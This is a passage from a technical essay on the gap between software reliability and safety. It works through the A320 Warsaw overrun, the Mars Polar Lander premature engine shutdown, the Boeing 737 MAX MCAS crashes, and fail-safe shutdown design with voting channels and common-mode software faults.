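Nothing in the Main Commission's report suggests that the software departed from its logic. The spoilers were fully up two seconds after the left leg compressed. The weakness was the requirement's assumption that an aircraft on the runway will soon press down on each leg with 6.3 tonnes. Leyman calculated that this assumption held up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. In gusty weather, Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots, leaving a margin of 3 knots, while Airbus's own manual allowed 15, leaving 8. The same software requirement was therefore less adequate at Lufthansa, because its manual allowed a faster approach.

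Leyman also estimated the aircraft's stopping distance under other conditions. In the actual conditions, it would have needed 3,160 metres, but the runway was 2,800 metres long. He writes that logic satisfied by one main leg and the nose wheel, as on the later A330 and A340, would have cut the stopping distance to 2,510 metres, but that figure comes from a column of his table that also removes aquaplaning. He estimates 2,745 metres for the change of logic alone, barely within the length of the runway. Keeping to 20 knots above the normal speed would alone have given 2,700 metres. Either change would have been enough, so it is hard to call one of them the real cause.

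The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, since they could have abandoned the landing and tried again, and named the braking logic as a contributing factor. It recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but a pilot who used it too early would create the hazard the interlock was meant to prevent.

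### The leg signal on Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander broke contact as planned on 3 December 1999, when it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, and NASA never heard from it again. To save money, the project had not equipped the lander to transmit data during the descent. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, names premature engine shutdown as the probable cause. The board had "little doubt" about this but could not rule out other causes. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a statement of the board's findings, lists six others as plausible, including loss of control and an unsurvivable landing site. The sequence below is therefore a reconstruction from the code and ground tests.

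1. At about 1,500 metres, while still on its parachute, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. In tests, the jolt of unfolding usually made the sensors signal a touchdown for between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If it got two touchdown readings in a row from one leg, it stored the value "true" for that leg.
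3. The jolt passed and the sensors went back to normal, but no instruction reset the stored value.
4. About a minute later the radar measured a height of 40 metres. The software looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any of them was signalling a touchdown at that moment. None was, so all three passed.
5. The software then allowed a touchdown to stop the engines. It found the stored "true" from a sensor it had just passed as healthy, and shut them down.

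The lander was descending at 13 metres per second at that point. Martian gravity is about 3.7 m/s², so after a fall of 40 metres it would have hit the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 50 miles an hour. Nobody was on board, so this counts as a safety case only if the loss of a spacecraft counts as an unacceptable loss.

Whether the error occurred on a given descent depended on how long the false signal lasted and when it began. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. For a signal of $d$ milliseconds between those limits, starting at a random moment, the chance of two readings is $(d-10)/10$, or 60% at 16 milliseconds. A false signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines. The JPL Special Review Board describes two tests on a similar lander, built for a 2001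 mission, in a chamber that simulated Martian temperatures. The longest signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, so both would have cut off the engines. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 lander.

### Both legs or any leg

The two designs combined their sensors in opposite ways because their designers feared opposite errors. The A320's reversers needed a signal from both legs because deploying them in the air could kill everyone on board. The lander's engines stopped on a signal from any one of three legs because the engines could tip the craft over if they fired for more than 50 milliseconds after contact.

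Suppose, using invented numbers, that each sensor has a 1% chance of signalling a landing that has not happened and a 1% chance of missing a real one, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of registering a false landing | Chance of missing a real landing |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two legs | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 |
| Any of three legs | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03 | 0.01³ = 0.000001 |

Each rule protects well against the error its designers feared but poorly against the other error. The sensors in the real accidents also weren't independent, because a single cause affected several legs at once: excess speed at Warsaw, and the jolt of the legs unfolding at Mars.

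### The requirement missing from the lander's software specification

The engineers of Mars Polar Lander knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the requirements for the whole lander included one meant to deal with them. The software was to start sampling the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant, but it was not to use the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The engineers later raised this height to 40 metres.

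Other engineers then wrote the software specification from that document. They carried over the sampling rate, the check for faulty sensors and the rule of two consecutive readings, but left out the sentence about when to start using the data. The software specification required a landing signal based on two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor. It did not specify when those readings had to occur, so readings taken as the legs unfolded satisfied it.

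Even the omitted sentence was less clear than it looks, because it did not mention false signals or explain its purpose. A programmer could also have read it as allowing the software to store early readings, as long as the engines did not respond to them until the lander was low enough. The program behaved this way. The 2001 lander's software had one extra line that reset the stored value at every reading.

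Several people came close to finding the problem. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later a group of engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and nobody mentioned the false signals. Before the landing, more than 50 JPL experts drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. They were satisfied after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software's design and testing to them.

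### What tests and proofs would have found

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program conforms to its specification. If $B$ is the set of behaviours the program can produce, and $S$ is again the set that meets the specification, the proof establishes that

$$B \subseteq S$$

Unlike testing, a proof covers all of $B$, but neither method examines whether $S$ itself contains hazardous behaviour.

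A tester working from the A320's stated conditions would have included a case with the left leg uncompressed and the wheels turning slowly, and would have expected the spoilers to stay down. The software's behaviour at Warsaw would have passed that test, and more tests of this kind would not have changed the result. A proof would have shown that the spoilers always stay down in that state.

Writing requirements in a formal language can still expose some of their faults. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the flight manual's description of the braking system into a formal notation and found ambiguities and gaps. But no translation could reveal that 6.3 tonnes per leg was too much to expect at 150 knots in a crosswind. Discovering that takes a calculation of lift like Leyman's, or a realistic trial of a fast landing on a flooded runway.

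A proof that Mars Polar Lander's software met its software specification would have succeeded, but a proof against the system requirements would probably have failed and exposed the error, provided that the verifiers counted storing a reading as using it. Verification can therefore catch a requirement lost between documents if someone checks the final program against the earlier one. The A320's flaw was already in the logic as stated, so there was no better document to compare it with.

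One result seems to contradict this. *Interface-Driven Model-Based Test Automation* (Blackburn, Busser and Nauman, 2002) reports that its authors modelled the requirements for the lander's touchdown software without knowing what had gone wrong, and identified the error in under 24 hours. However, the paper also mentions that the legs could give a false signal on locking into place. An earlier paper on the same work, *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing* (Blackburn, Busser and colleagues, 2001), adds that the software should have ignored this signal. If their model included that expectation, as it probably did, they were testing against a better specification than the programmers had.

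A test of the whole lander could have found the error without any such requirement, because the engineers would have seen the command to stop the engines. They ran one on 4 June 1998, unfolding the legs with the flight software running. The sensors produced no signals because an error in a drawing had led technicians to wire them wrongly. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads by hand to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. Engineers also tested the software with a sensor stuck on. The software correctly ignored that sensor, which gave them some confidence in it, although it could not handle a brief false signal.

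A test on the 2001 lander eventually revealed the error by accident. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it at once, but the engines still shut down later, before the simulated landing.

### Whether these were failures

As with the English reactor, many engineers would object that both systems did fail. They would argue that the aircraft's true requirement was to stop safely and the lander's was to land safely, regardless of what was written in the documents, and that neither met its requirement. On this view, the accidents were dangerous failures, and a proper measure of reliability would have counted them.

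Experts agree on the events of the Mars loss but describe it differently. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed NASA's Mars missions, noted that the software requirements did not include clearing false signals, yet identified the underlying cause as inadequate software design and testing. Blackburn and colleagues call it a design flaw. Leveson avoids the word "failure" and says the software did not adequately control the descent speed.

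The choice affects what a reliability figure means. Testers who define failure as a departure from the written specification can count failures before anyone uses the system, but their count will leave out accidents like these two. Defining failure as a departure from what people actually needed includes both accidents, but it requires either tests realistic enough to produce the bad outcome or evidence from use. Mars Polar Lander had only one landing to provide such evidence. The aircraft at Warsaw had already made 6,721 flights, which would support a high estimate of its reliability in ordinary landings but provide very little evidence about a fast landing in a tailwind on a flooded runway.

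Either definition works if people keep to it, and those who treat safety as a kind of reliability generally need the second. It is dangerous to measure reliability by the first definition and draw conclusions by the second, as when a team shows that its software meets the specification and then assures others that the aircraft will stop. The definition also affects where engineers look for the fault. At Warsaw, a programmer who searched the code for a departure from the specified braking logic would have found nothing to correct.

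## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard that passed the failure calculations

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In each case a sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Flawed requirements contributed to the Warsaw and Mars accidents without a sensor failure, but in these crashes a component did fail. Boeing had also considered beforehand that the software might activate when it should not. It had assigned that event a severity class, and the design met the failure probability allowed for that class.

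### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that US regulators first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous model's, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), gives two reasons for correcting this tendency. Regulations do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

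Boeing made the correction partly in software, with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise the nose by pulling on the control column, which moves hinged panels called elevators at the stabiliser's rear edge. They can also "trim" the aircraft by turning the whole stabiliser with electric switches, so that they don't have to keep pulling. MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

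A pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS activated again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted any electric nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable this interlock while MCAS was operating, because a pilot in a steep turn is pulling back just when MCAS is meant to act.

MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27° a second. In the original design it could move it by at most 0.6°, out of a possible 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5°. A full activation at low speed therefore went from

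$$\frac{0.6}{0.27} \approx 2.2 \text{ seconds} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2.5}{0.27} \approx 9.3 \text{ seconds}$$

Under the old limit, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser 0.6° and stopped before most pilots could react. Under the new limit, the stabiliser moved further the longer the pilot took to stop it.

### From a false reading to a dive

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, and the mechanics did not detect the error.

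On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for 96 minutes. MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. They flew on, trimming with a hand-turned wheel. After landing, the captain reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

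A different crew took the same aircraft up the next morning as flight 610. The sequence below combines KNKT's account with NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency:

1. As the nose lifted off the runway, the stick shaker started. The captain's speed and altitude readings soon disagreed with the first officer's.
2. Two minutes later the flaps were fully up, and MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed back, and five seconds later it moved again.
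3. The crew extended the flaps, and MCAS stayed off for almost two minutes.
4. They raised the flaps again. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it with the trim switches while the first officer worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed.
5. The captain handed over control. The first officer trimmed too little after each activation, until holding the nose up took a pull of 103 pounds. Regulations allow at most 75, and only for a short time. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

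Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told 737 MAX pilots to respond to such movements by setting the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leaving them there.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59° above the right one. With the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of this movement. He fully countered a second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew apparently set the cutout switches, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which means the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS activated once more and the aircraft pitched down. All 157 people on board died.

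Resistance in the hand-turned wheel may explain why the motor was reconnected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), explains that the wheel becomes harder to move at higher speeds and the further the stabiliser is out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this resistance.

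### The severity class

Before approving an airliner, regulators require its maker to judge how bad the effects of each possible malfunction would be. That judgement, called a functional hazard assessment, determines how probable the malfunction may be and how thoroughly engineers must analyse it. Boeing placed the malfunctions involving MCAS and its sensors in four classes:

| Class | Allowed probability | Malfunction |
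|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | MCAS does not work |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | MCAS activates unintentionally in normal flight |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | MCAS activates unintentionally in the outer part of the flight envelope |
| Catastrophic | "Extremely improbable" | One angle-of-attack sensor is lost and the other reads wrongly |

KNKT treats these figures as probabilities per flight hour. The flight envelope is the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft can fly, and the aircraft spends little time in the outer part of it.

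"Major" meant that a malfunction might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing's pilots first tested unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, with the 0.6° limit, and found that they could hold the nose up with the column alone, so the class was reasonable for that design. Because only the two highest classes require a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, Boeing did not create a fault tree specifically for unintended activation.

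To meet the hazardous figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by $10^{-3}$, the chance of the aircraft being in the outer part of the envelope at the time:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

A system with a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ could therefore meet the requirement for the hazardous class, although the less severe major class required $10^{-5}$. JATR objects that the $10^{-3}$ discount comes from guidance on choosing flight tests and was never meant for this purpose. The discount was also irrelevant to the accidents, in which MCAS activated during an ordinary climb.

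### Why one sensor was enough

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. According to KNKT, Boeing reported 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s over 17 years, mostly due to failures of these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That gives a rate of about

$$\frac{25}{240{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-7} \text{ per flight hour}$$

This is a hundred times better than the major class requires, so there was no numerical reason to connect the second sensor.

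KNKT's estimate is less favourable. It assumes that 250 aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown 2,000 hours each by the time of the Lion Air accident. One failure in those million sensor hours gives a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour. That rate still meets the requirement for a major failure but not for a hazardous one, which is how KNKT thinks the malfunction should have been classified. However, one failure is weak evidence, because a sensor that exactly met $10^{-7}$ would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a million hours.

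The allowed probability itself is more revealing. In the fleet's 500,000 flight hours, a rate of $10^{-5}$ permits

$$500{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 5$$

sensor failures that activate MCAS. Only one had occurred, so the aircraft was within its numerical limit on the day it crashed.

Whether such a failure causes a crash depends on the crew:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{activation}) \times P(\text{crew does not recover} \mid \text{activation})$$

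KNKT points out that the probability analysis did not include human error, even though it relied on pilots to make the malfunction harmless. In effect, Boeing set the second factor to zero. Two of the three flights described above crashed. Three flights are far too few for a good estimate, but if two in three activations did lead to a crash, activations at the permitted rate would cause one crash every 150,000 flight hours on average.

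### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance and used them on all its models. The NTSB and KNKT compared those assumptions with what the crews did.

| Assumption | On the three flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unintended movement | The stick shaker and conflicting instruments competed for their attention, and the first crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to identify the problem |
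| They respond within about 4 seconds | The captain of flight 610 pulled the column within 2 seconds, but used the trim switches only after 10 |
| They trim away the extra force at once | The first officer of flight 610 and the Ethiopian captain trimmed away only part of it |
| They follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The crew of flight 610 never identified a runaway, and the Ethiopian crew apparently set the switches while still out of trim |

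The four seconds allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. The stabiliser moves at 0.27° a second, so it moves only 1.1° in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The captain of flight 610 took ten seconds, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser by its full 2.5°.

JATR found no study supporting the FAA's timings. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The FAA also wrote the guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer response times, even for events they expected.

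The simulator tests also left out most of what made the real malfunction confusing. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but they had no stick shaker and no conflicting speed and altitude readings. KNKT adds that MCAS did not look like the runaway that pilots train for. A runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and stayed off for five seconds afterwards.

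Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activations. They judged several to be no worse than one, because they assumed that the pilot would undo each movement completely. Suppose that each activation turns the stabiliser by $a$ degrees and the pilot then trims back by $r$. After $n$ rounds it is out of position by

$$n(a - r)$$

If the pilot's correction $r$ equals the MCAS movement $a$, the stabiliser ends up where it started, however many rounds $n$ there are. If $a$ is 2.5° and the pilot trims back only 1.5°, four rounds leave the stabiliser 4° from where it started, close to its physical limit. Trimming a little could be worse than not trimming at all, because MCAS repeated its command only after the pilot had used the trim switches.

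### How the larger limit escaped a new analysis

Boeing did not update its documented safety analysis of the MCAS software for the 2.5° low-speed limit. The company reasoned that high-speed flight was the critical case, and the high-speed limit had barely changed. KNKT's report contradicts itself on whether Boeing's pilots tested the new limit in the simulator. One part says that they tried the full low-speed movement and rated it minor, and another says that they never simulated 2.5°. Neither account includes a test with a faulty sensor or repeated activations.

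Boeing had separately analysed failures of the angle-of-attack sensors, but only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other reads wrongly. Since two independent failures are much less likely than one, it judged the combination improbable enough to be acceptable even if the result was catastrophic. JATR found that Boeing did not examine less severe failures, because the worst case seemed to cover them, and did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. Because MCAS relied on a single sensor, a failure of that sensor was enough to bring down the aircraft.

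The approval process made this harder to notice. For an updated aircraft, the FAA reviews the changes and whatever they affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they were not reviewed, although their readings could now move the stabiliser. Boeing also spread its description of MCAS across several documents. JATR believes that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, the FAA would probably have asked for a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, on the grounds that it worked in the background.

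Investigators for the US House of Representatives placed more of the blame on the organisations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The investigators also found that competition from Airbus's A320neo had pushed Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). That pressure may help explain why the assumptions went unchallenged, but they were standard in the industry.

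### The redesign

Boeing described three changes to MCAS in its response to KNKT's report:

- MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Its movement always stays within a limit that pilots can override with the control column.

The company also said it would revise its manuals and pilot training. The FAA's review before the return to service lists the single sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated commands as its second.

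The first change makes MCAS less reliable, because a fault in either sensor can now turn it off, but it also prevents a single faulty sensor from activating it. Boeing could accept the lower reliability because it had classed the loss of MCAS as minor. JATR's pilots found nothing unsafe when they flew steep high-speed turns in the simulator without MCAS, although their session was short.

Comparing the sensors does not help if both are wrong in the same way, as they might be if one shop miscalibrated both. The other two changes still protect the aircraft in that case, and they remove most of the dependence on a quick and complete response from the pilot.

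### A bad requirement or a bad failure analysis

On one reading of the accidents, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Nothing in KNKT's, JATR's or the NTSB's findings suggests a coding error. MCAS received a falsely high angle-of-attack reading while the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. It then moved the stabiliser at the specified rate, up to the specified limit, and again after the specified five seconds. On an earlier 737, the same false reading would have set off the stick shaker and disrupted the captain's instruments, but there was no MCAS to push the nose down. JATR's general warning that complying with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety" also fits this reading. JATR reports that some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons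 behind them.

On the other reading, a component failed and Boeing analysed the failure badly. Both accidents began with a sensor whose output was wrong by a wide margin. KNKT says that a failure modes and effects analysis, already a long-established technique, could have identified the sensor as a single point of failure. JATR found that Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design, which ranked removing a hazard above relying on pilots to deal with it. The NTSB notes that, under FAA guidance, one condition for assuming that pilots will respond correctly is that the manufacturer designs controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. On this view, better reliability engineering would have exposed the problem without any new idea of safety.

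The second reading is right that these were dangerous failures and that established methods could have caught them. But a more careful calculation of the failure rate would not have been enough. If Boeing had drawn a fault tree and kept unintended activation in the major class, its analysts would have found the single sensor, entered a rate of around $10^{-7}$, compared it with the permitted $10^{-5}$ and passed the design. To reject it, they would also have needed to know that ordinary crews might not recover. Many reliability engineers would include that question in a proper failure analysis, since the answer determines the severity class. But Boeing could not have answered it from the sensor's failure record. It would have had to put airline pilots in a simulator with a faulty sensor, a shaking control column and false airspeed readings, and measure how long they took to respond.

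## Shutdown systems: unreliable but safe

Boeing made MCAS safer partly by making it less reliable. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when something goes wrong. Protection systems on railways and in industrial plants follow this principle, so they can stop trains or processes unnecessarily without hurting anyone. How safe they are depends on what happens after the stop and on whether they also stop when they need to.

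### Signals and plants that stop

A railway signal can be wired so that its green light comes on only while current holds a relay, an electrical switch, in position. If a wire breaks or the battery runs down, the relay drops and the signal turns red, which delays trains. Railway engineers call this a right-side failure. In a wrong-side failure, the signal stays green when it should be red, as might happen if a stray wire touched the relay's wire and fed it current. Engineers guard against this with good insulation and locked cabinets. They can also wire the relay to need two complete circuits, so that it would take two stray wires to cause a false green.

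A design is fail-safe only against the faults its designers anticipated. In January 1876, a blizzard at Abbots Ripton, England, jammed signals in the clear position. An express ran into a coal train, a second express hit the wreckage, and 13 people died.

A plant protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature, and stops the process when one passes a limit called its set point. As with the signal, designers try to make the plant need power to keep running. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the chain reaction.

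The safe state can change during a process. Margetts (1987) notes that in a batch chemical plant the right emergency shutdown depends on the stage of the batch. While the vessel is filling or emptying, the controller can abandon its sequence and set the valves to their safe positions. Once the chemicals are reacting, they may need more cooling, which is why freezing the controls was dangerous at the English reactor described earlier.

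### One program written in two ways

Rushby retells Leveson's example of software in a nuclear reactor's protection system. The program compares several plant variables with their set points and marks any that are out of limits as "tripped". The protection system shuts down the reactor if certain combinations of variables are tripped.

The obvious way to write this program is to mark every variable normal at first, then check each one and mark it tripped if it is out of limits. The other way is to mark every variable tripped at first and change a mark to normal only after finding that the reading is within limits.

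Suppose a program checks four variables, any one of which can trigger a reactor shutdown. The coolant flow has fallen too low, and something interrupts the program after it has checked two of the variables.

| Variable | Actual reading | Mark if all start normal | Mark if all start tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Within limits | Normal | Normal |
| Temperature | Within limits | Normal | Normal |
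| Coolant flow | Too low | Normal, never checked | Tripped, never checked |
| Neutron level | Within limits | Normal, never checked | Tripped, never checked |
| **Result** | | **Reactor keeps running** | **Reactor shuts down** |

If the coolant flow had been normal, the same interruption would have made no difference to the first program, but the second would have shut down the reactor unnecessarily. Rushby calls the plant in that case "unreliable, but not unsafe".

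The second program needs a watchdog timer, a separate clock that ends a run if the program stalls or enters an endless loop. The shutdown logic must also wait for the run to end before it reads the marks, or every run would begin by stopping the reactor. Starting with everything tripped protects only against incomplete runs. If the flow sensor sticks at a normal reading, both programs mark the flow as normal and the reactor keeps running.

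When a run finishes, the two programs give the same result for every set of readings. A tester who never interrupted them would find no difference, and an operator who counted outages would prefer the first program.

### Missed shutdowns and false trips

A protection system can miss a real demand (an occasion when the plant needs to stop) or make a false trip (stopping the plant when nothing is wrong). With a single sensor, engineers can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If they lower the temperature at which the system trips, it will miss fewer emergencies but stop the plant for more harmless fluctuations.

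Extra channels offer more choice. A channel is a sensor with its own logic, and the system combines the channels by a vote. A one-out-of-two system shuts down if either channel trips, and a two-out-of-two system only if both do. Let $p$ be the chance that a channel misses a real demand, and $q$ the chance that it trips falsely in a given year. If the channels are independent, a one-out-of-two system misses a demand only when both channels miss it, and avoids a false trip only when neither channel makes one:

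$$P(\text{miss}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{false trip}) = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

For two-out-of-two the formulas change places. A two-out-of-three system goes wrong when at least two of its three channels do:

$$P(\text{miss}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3, \qquad P(\text{false trip}) = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.01, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of missing a real demand | Chance of a false trip |
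|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |

Adding a second channel under the one-out-of-two rule makes missed shutdowns a hundred times rarer and roughly doubles the false trips, so the plant is safer but stops more often. Two-out-of-three requires a third channel, and makes both missed shutdowns and false trips about 34 times rarer than with a single channel.

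The choice between one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three depends on how much worse a missed shutdown is than a false trip. If the plant has one real demand a year, one-out-of-two avoids 0.000198 missed shutdowns a year but adds 0.0196 false trips, so it is the better choice only if a missed shutdown is more than 99 times as bad as a false trip. If real demands come once in ten years, the threshold rises to 990 times. A missed shutdown that causes a reactor accident would easily pass either threshold, but one that ruins a batch of paint might not.

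In *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*, process-safety engineer William Mostia discusses this trade-off for chemical plants. He says designs such as one-out-of-two put being available in an emergency ahead of keeping the process running. In many cases, he blames frequent trips on poor design rather than on an inherent conflict between safety and reliability. The table supports this view when there is money for a third channel. With only two, engineers can't avoid the conflict by voting and have to build better channels.

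### The same software in every channel

Squaring $p$ is valid only if a miss in one channel doesn't make a miss in the other more likely. This assumption is reasonable for worn relays and broken wires, but not for copies of a program, which share every fault. If all the misses come from a software fault and the channels get nearly the same readings, the probability of a miss stays at 0.01 under every voting rule in the table.

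Sharing a small part of the risk is enough to spoil the arithmetic. Suppose one-tenth of each channel's 0.01 comes from a fault common to both, and the rest is independent. A one-out-of-two system then misses a demand with probability

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

which is eleven times the figure for fully independent channels. No number of extra channels will bring it below 0.001.

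*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) collects cases in which this happened. In June 2020, an Airbus A330's three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case of this kind.

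In one of the experiments that cast doubt on separately written versions, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program to the same requirements. All the programs passed an acceptance test, but further tests revealed more shared faults than expected if the faults were independent. Ashmore and colleagues caution that students' programs may not resemble aircraft software written under strict rules. Nuclear engineers often have the channels measure different things, such as pressure and temperature, so that the inputs differ as well as the programs.

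Identical responses in a main system and its backup caused a large disruption in Britain on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, uses a computer to extract the British part of each flight plan for its controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened:

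1. The computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included a waypoint at Devil's Lake in North Dakota, with the code DVL.
2. The software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It settled on Deauville in France, which also has the code DVL, and confirmed that DVL was in the airline's original plan.
3. The DVL in that plan was the one in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived.
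4. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, so that none of it would reach the controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, went through the same steps and disconnected itself too. About 20 seconds had passed since the plan arrived.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 on a typical busy day, so NATS limited departures. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

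The NATS system is a well-documented case of a system that was unreliable but safe. Its safety depended on more than the shutdown. Limits on departures cannot hold back aircraft already in the air, so NATS also needed controllers with enough capacity to handle those flights and staff who could enter flight plans manually.

The Ariane 5 rocket lost to reused software had a similar arrangement, with two inertial reference units that ran the same program. A number grew too large for the space the software had for it, and both units shut down as their designers intended, the backup a moment before the active one. On the ground, this might have delayed the launch, but a rocket in flight cannot steer without the data these units provide.

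### When stopping is the hazard

A system with no safe state has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. Flight controls are the standard example. A pacemaker is another, at least in a patient whose heart would not beat adequately without it.

The earlier bound on $P(H)$, the probability of hazardous behaviour, shows how this brings safety and reliability together. Let $f$ be the share of departures from the specification that are hazardous. The bound then becomes an equation:

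$$P(H) = P(H \cap S) + f\,(1 - R(t))$$

For a railway signal that nearly always fails to red, $f$ is close to zero, and the signal can fail often without creating much danger. If losing the function is always hazardous, $f$ is 1. If the specification also contains no hazardous behaviour, the first term is zero and the equation becomes

$$P(H) = 1 - R(t)$$

Safety and reliability are then the same quantity, so an engineer who improves one improves the other. Both conditions are necessary. MCAS was part of an aircraft's flight controls, but it did not meet the second condition.

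Designers of fail-operational systems plan for a series of faults. Rushby gives the sequence "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", in which the system must remain fully operational after each of the first two failures and only needs to reach a safe state after the third. An aircraft's control surface, for example, may lock in the neutral position if a majority of its computers no longer agree.

The number of faults a design can survive depends on how its computers fail. Rushby compares two ways of organising four computers. One can tolerate three failures if each failed computer stops. The other can tolerate only one failure, but the faulty computer may do anything, including sending different wrong values to different parts of the system. It is therefore useful for a single computer to stop when it fails, even where all four stopping would be a disaster.

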